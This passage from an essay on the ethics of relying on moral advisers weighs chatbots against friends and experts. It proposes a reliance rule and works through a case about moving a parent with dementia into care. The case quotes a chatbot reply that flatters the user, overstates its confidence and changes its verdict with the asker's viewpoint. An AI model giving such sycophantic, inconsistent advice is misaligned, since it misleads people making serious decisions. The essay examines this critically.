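Howell sees little wrong with relying on somebody for the facts behind a moral decision. He finds it somewhat more troubling to ask a priest to apply values you already hold, and most troubling to take a new basic value from the priest. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would do something like the second, applying values you already hold.

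Richter points out that current chatbots usually don't make their ethical assumptions explicit. If a chatbot's advice is based only on which sale would produce the most happiness, it may give very little weight to your promise to your uncle. You might then think the advice applied your own values when you had actually taken on a new one.

Several arguments in the debate change when the adviser is a chatbot:

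- **Bias.** Tom and Sara's friend can help because the friend doesn't share their interests. A chatbot has no use for your $100 either, but it may agree with you anyway, so Sliwa's argument is weaker unless you hide what you want.
- **Risk.** Enoch's argument needs an adviser who is more likely to be right than you are. You may have watched a friend handle family quarrels for years, but a chatbot's published scores are mostly for other kinds of question.
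- **Understanding.** Hills's objection could become weaker, because a chatbot will explain a reason as often as you like and invent similar cases for you to practise on. You have to ask it to, though.
- **Habit.** Covaci's worry about repeated deference becomes stronger. A friend would get tired of your tenth question of the day and might tell you to decide for yourself. Richter argues that people need this kind of resistance to develop critical judgement, and warns that judgement may waste away if they hand moral questions to AI.

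Landes and colleagues add that deferring to a language model is particularly inappropriate because it produces likely text without any commitment to truth. That seems too strong, since a thermometer has no commitment to truth either, and ignoring one that has proved accurate would be foolish. The model's lack of commitment is a reason to want outside evidence that it is reliable, which is hard to get for moral advice. It also means that you can't share responsibility with the model, so if you break your promise to your uncle on its advice, you still owe him the apology.

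### A rule for relying on advice

These arguments suggest that laypeople should rely more on the advice when they have more outside evidence that the adviser is reliable on that kind of question, and when they are less competent to judge it themselves. They should rely on it less when the possible harm is greater, is harder to undo, or falls more on other people.

| | Good outside evidence of reliability | Little outside evidence |
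|---|---|---|
| You know the subject well | Count the verdict as evidence, alongside your own judgement | Use only the considerations |
| You know little about the subject | You can adopt the verdict if a mistake would be minor and easy to undo | Use the considerations, and find someone who knows more |

When a mistake could be serious, it makes sense to rely less on the advice. Someone who would otherwise adopt its verdict can count the verdict as evidence instead, and someone who would otherwise count it as evidence can use only the considerations the advice raises.

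The rule may seem to conflict with Enoch, who treats the risk of wrongdoing as a reason to defer. High stakes make it more important to listen to an adviser you know is better than you are. But if you don't know that, they make it more dangerous to trust the adviser and more worthwhile to look for a better one. High stakes don't make your own untested opinion any safer either. Relying less on a chatbot shouldn't mean doing whatever you already wanted to do, or doing nothing.

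### Moving a parent into care

Suppose your mother is 82, has dementia and lives alone. Nine years ago, before she was ill, you promised never to put her in a home. In the past month she has left the gas on twice, and a neighbour found her in the street at two in the morning. Your sister, who lives nearby, wants to keep her at home. You live three hours away and lie awake worrying. A care home will hold a room for her until Friday. You explain all this to a chatbot, and it replies:

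> I can hear how much you love her. Keeping her safe is the deepest way to honour your promise. She asked for it before her illness, when she couldn't have known what she would need. You should take the room. She will settle within a few weeks with familiar things around her.

You know your mother well but know little about dementia care. A mistake could do serious harm, much of it to her, and would be hard to undo if you gave up her flat. Under the rule, you would start by using the answer only as a list of things to consider.

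**Style.** In plain words, the advice is to take the room because she isn't safe alone, she made the request before she was ill, and she will settle. This version leaves out the line about honouring your promise, which only made breaking the promise sound better. The verdict may still be right, but you have one less bad reason to accept it.

**Confidence.** The chatbot's advice states without qualification that your mother will settle, though the chatbot has never met her. When you ask for a probability, it gives 85%. Her doctor tells you that nobody can predict this so precisely, and you stop relying on the prediction. The chatbot's claim that she isn't safe alone is easier to check. According to your sister's notes, all three incidents happened after the carer had left for the day. This supports the claim, but it also suggests paying for care at night.

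The advice depends on the unstated claim that a wish stops counting once illness has changed what a person needs. If that were true, nobody could make plans for their own dementia. But if an earlier wish always came first, you would have to leave your mother in danger. You need to know what she meant by her wish, so this is the time to ask someone who knows the family.

Your mother's oldest friend remembers that your mother made you promise just after visiting a cousin who shared a room in a care home and could never go outside. Your mother may have been thinking of places like that. The chatbot didn't raise this possibility or suggest asking her what she wants now. When you ask, she talks about her garden and about seeing your sister. Because the chatbot missed both points, it deserves less trust as a judge of the whole question.

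**Flattery and consistency.** You describe the case neutrally in five new conversations, and the chatbot recommends the care home in three of them. When you describe it from your sister's point of view, it recommends care at home all five times. The verdict seems to depend on who is asking, so you give it almost no weight. You still consider the points it raised, including a suggestion in your sister's version to fit a valve that shuts off the gas.

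**Outside checks.** A second chatbot also recommends the home, but this adds little evidence because models often make the same mistakes. The home's manager agrees, but benefits from filling a room. Your mother's nurse thinks that your mother can't safely be alone at night, even with alarms on the doors. You have good reason to rely on the nurse about that, because she visits your mother each week, hasn't seen any of this advice, and gains nothing from the decision.

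The chatbot's track record gives you no reason to rely on it more here. Its published scores don't cover decisions like this one, and its sensible advice about your laptop is very little evidence that its advice about dementia is good.

You have set aside the chatbot's verdict, but ignoring its warning as well would be a serious mistake. If you spent two weeks thinking while your mother slept alone, she could wander out again and die. So your sister stays with her tonight. You are deferring to the nurse mostly about facts, and you can act on her judgement before you settle the moral question.

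The next day, you ask whether your mother can try the home for four weeks while you keep her flat. The home has a garden and is close to your sister, so it may not be what your mother was afraid of. You and your sister agree that if she is still miserable at the end, you will move her back to her flat and pay for care at night. This plan could still turn out badly, but it avoids the immediate danger and lets you reverse the decision.

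If the chatbot had recommended the home in every version, and the nurse had separately suggested it, you could have counted the chatbot's verdict as some evidence. You would still have needed your own judgement and the nurse's to have enough reason to adopt it.

You would need more help if your sister still objected, if your mother resisted even a trial stay, or if her friend remembered her ruling out good homes as well as bad ones. You would also need it if you stood to gain from the move, for example by selling the flat. A clinical ethicist helps patients, families and medical staff with moral decisions about care, and your mother's doctor may know how to reach one. The ethicist would probably ask two questions the chatbot didn't: how far your mother can still take part in the decision, and who has the legal authority to make it if she can't.
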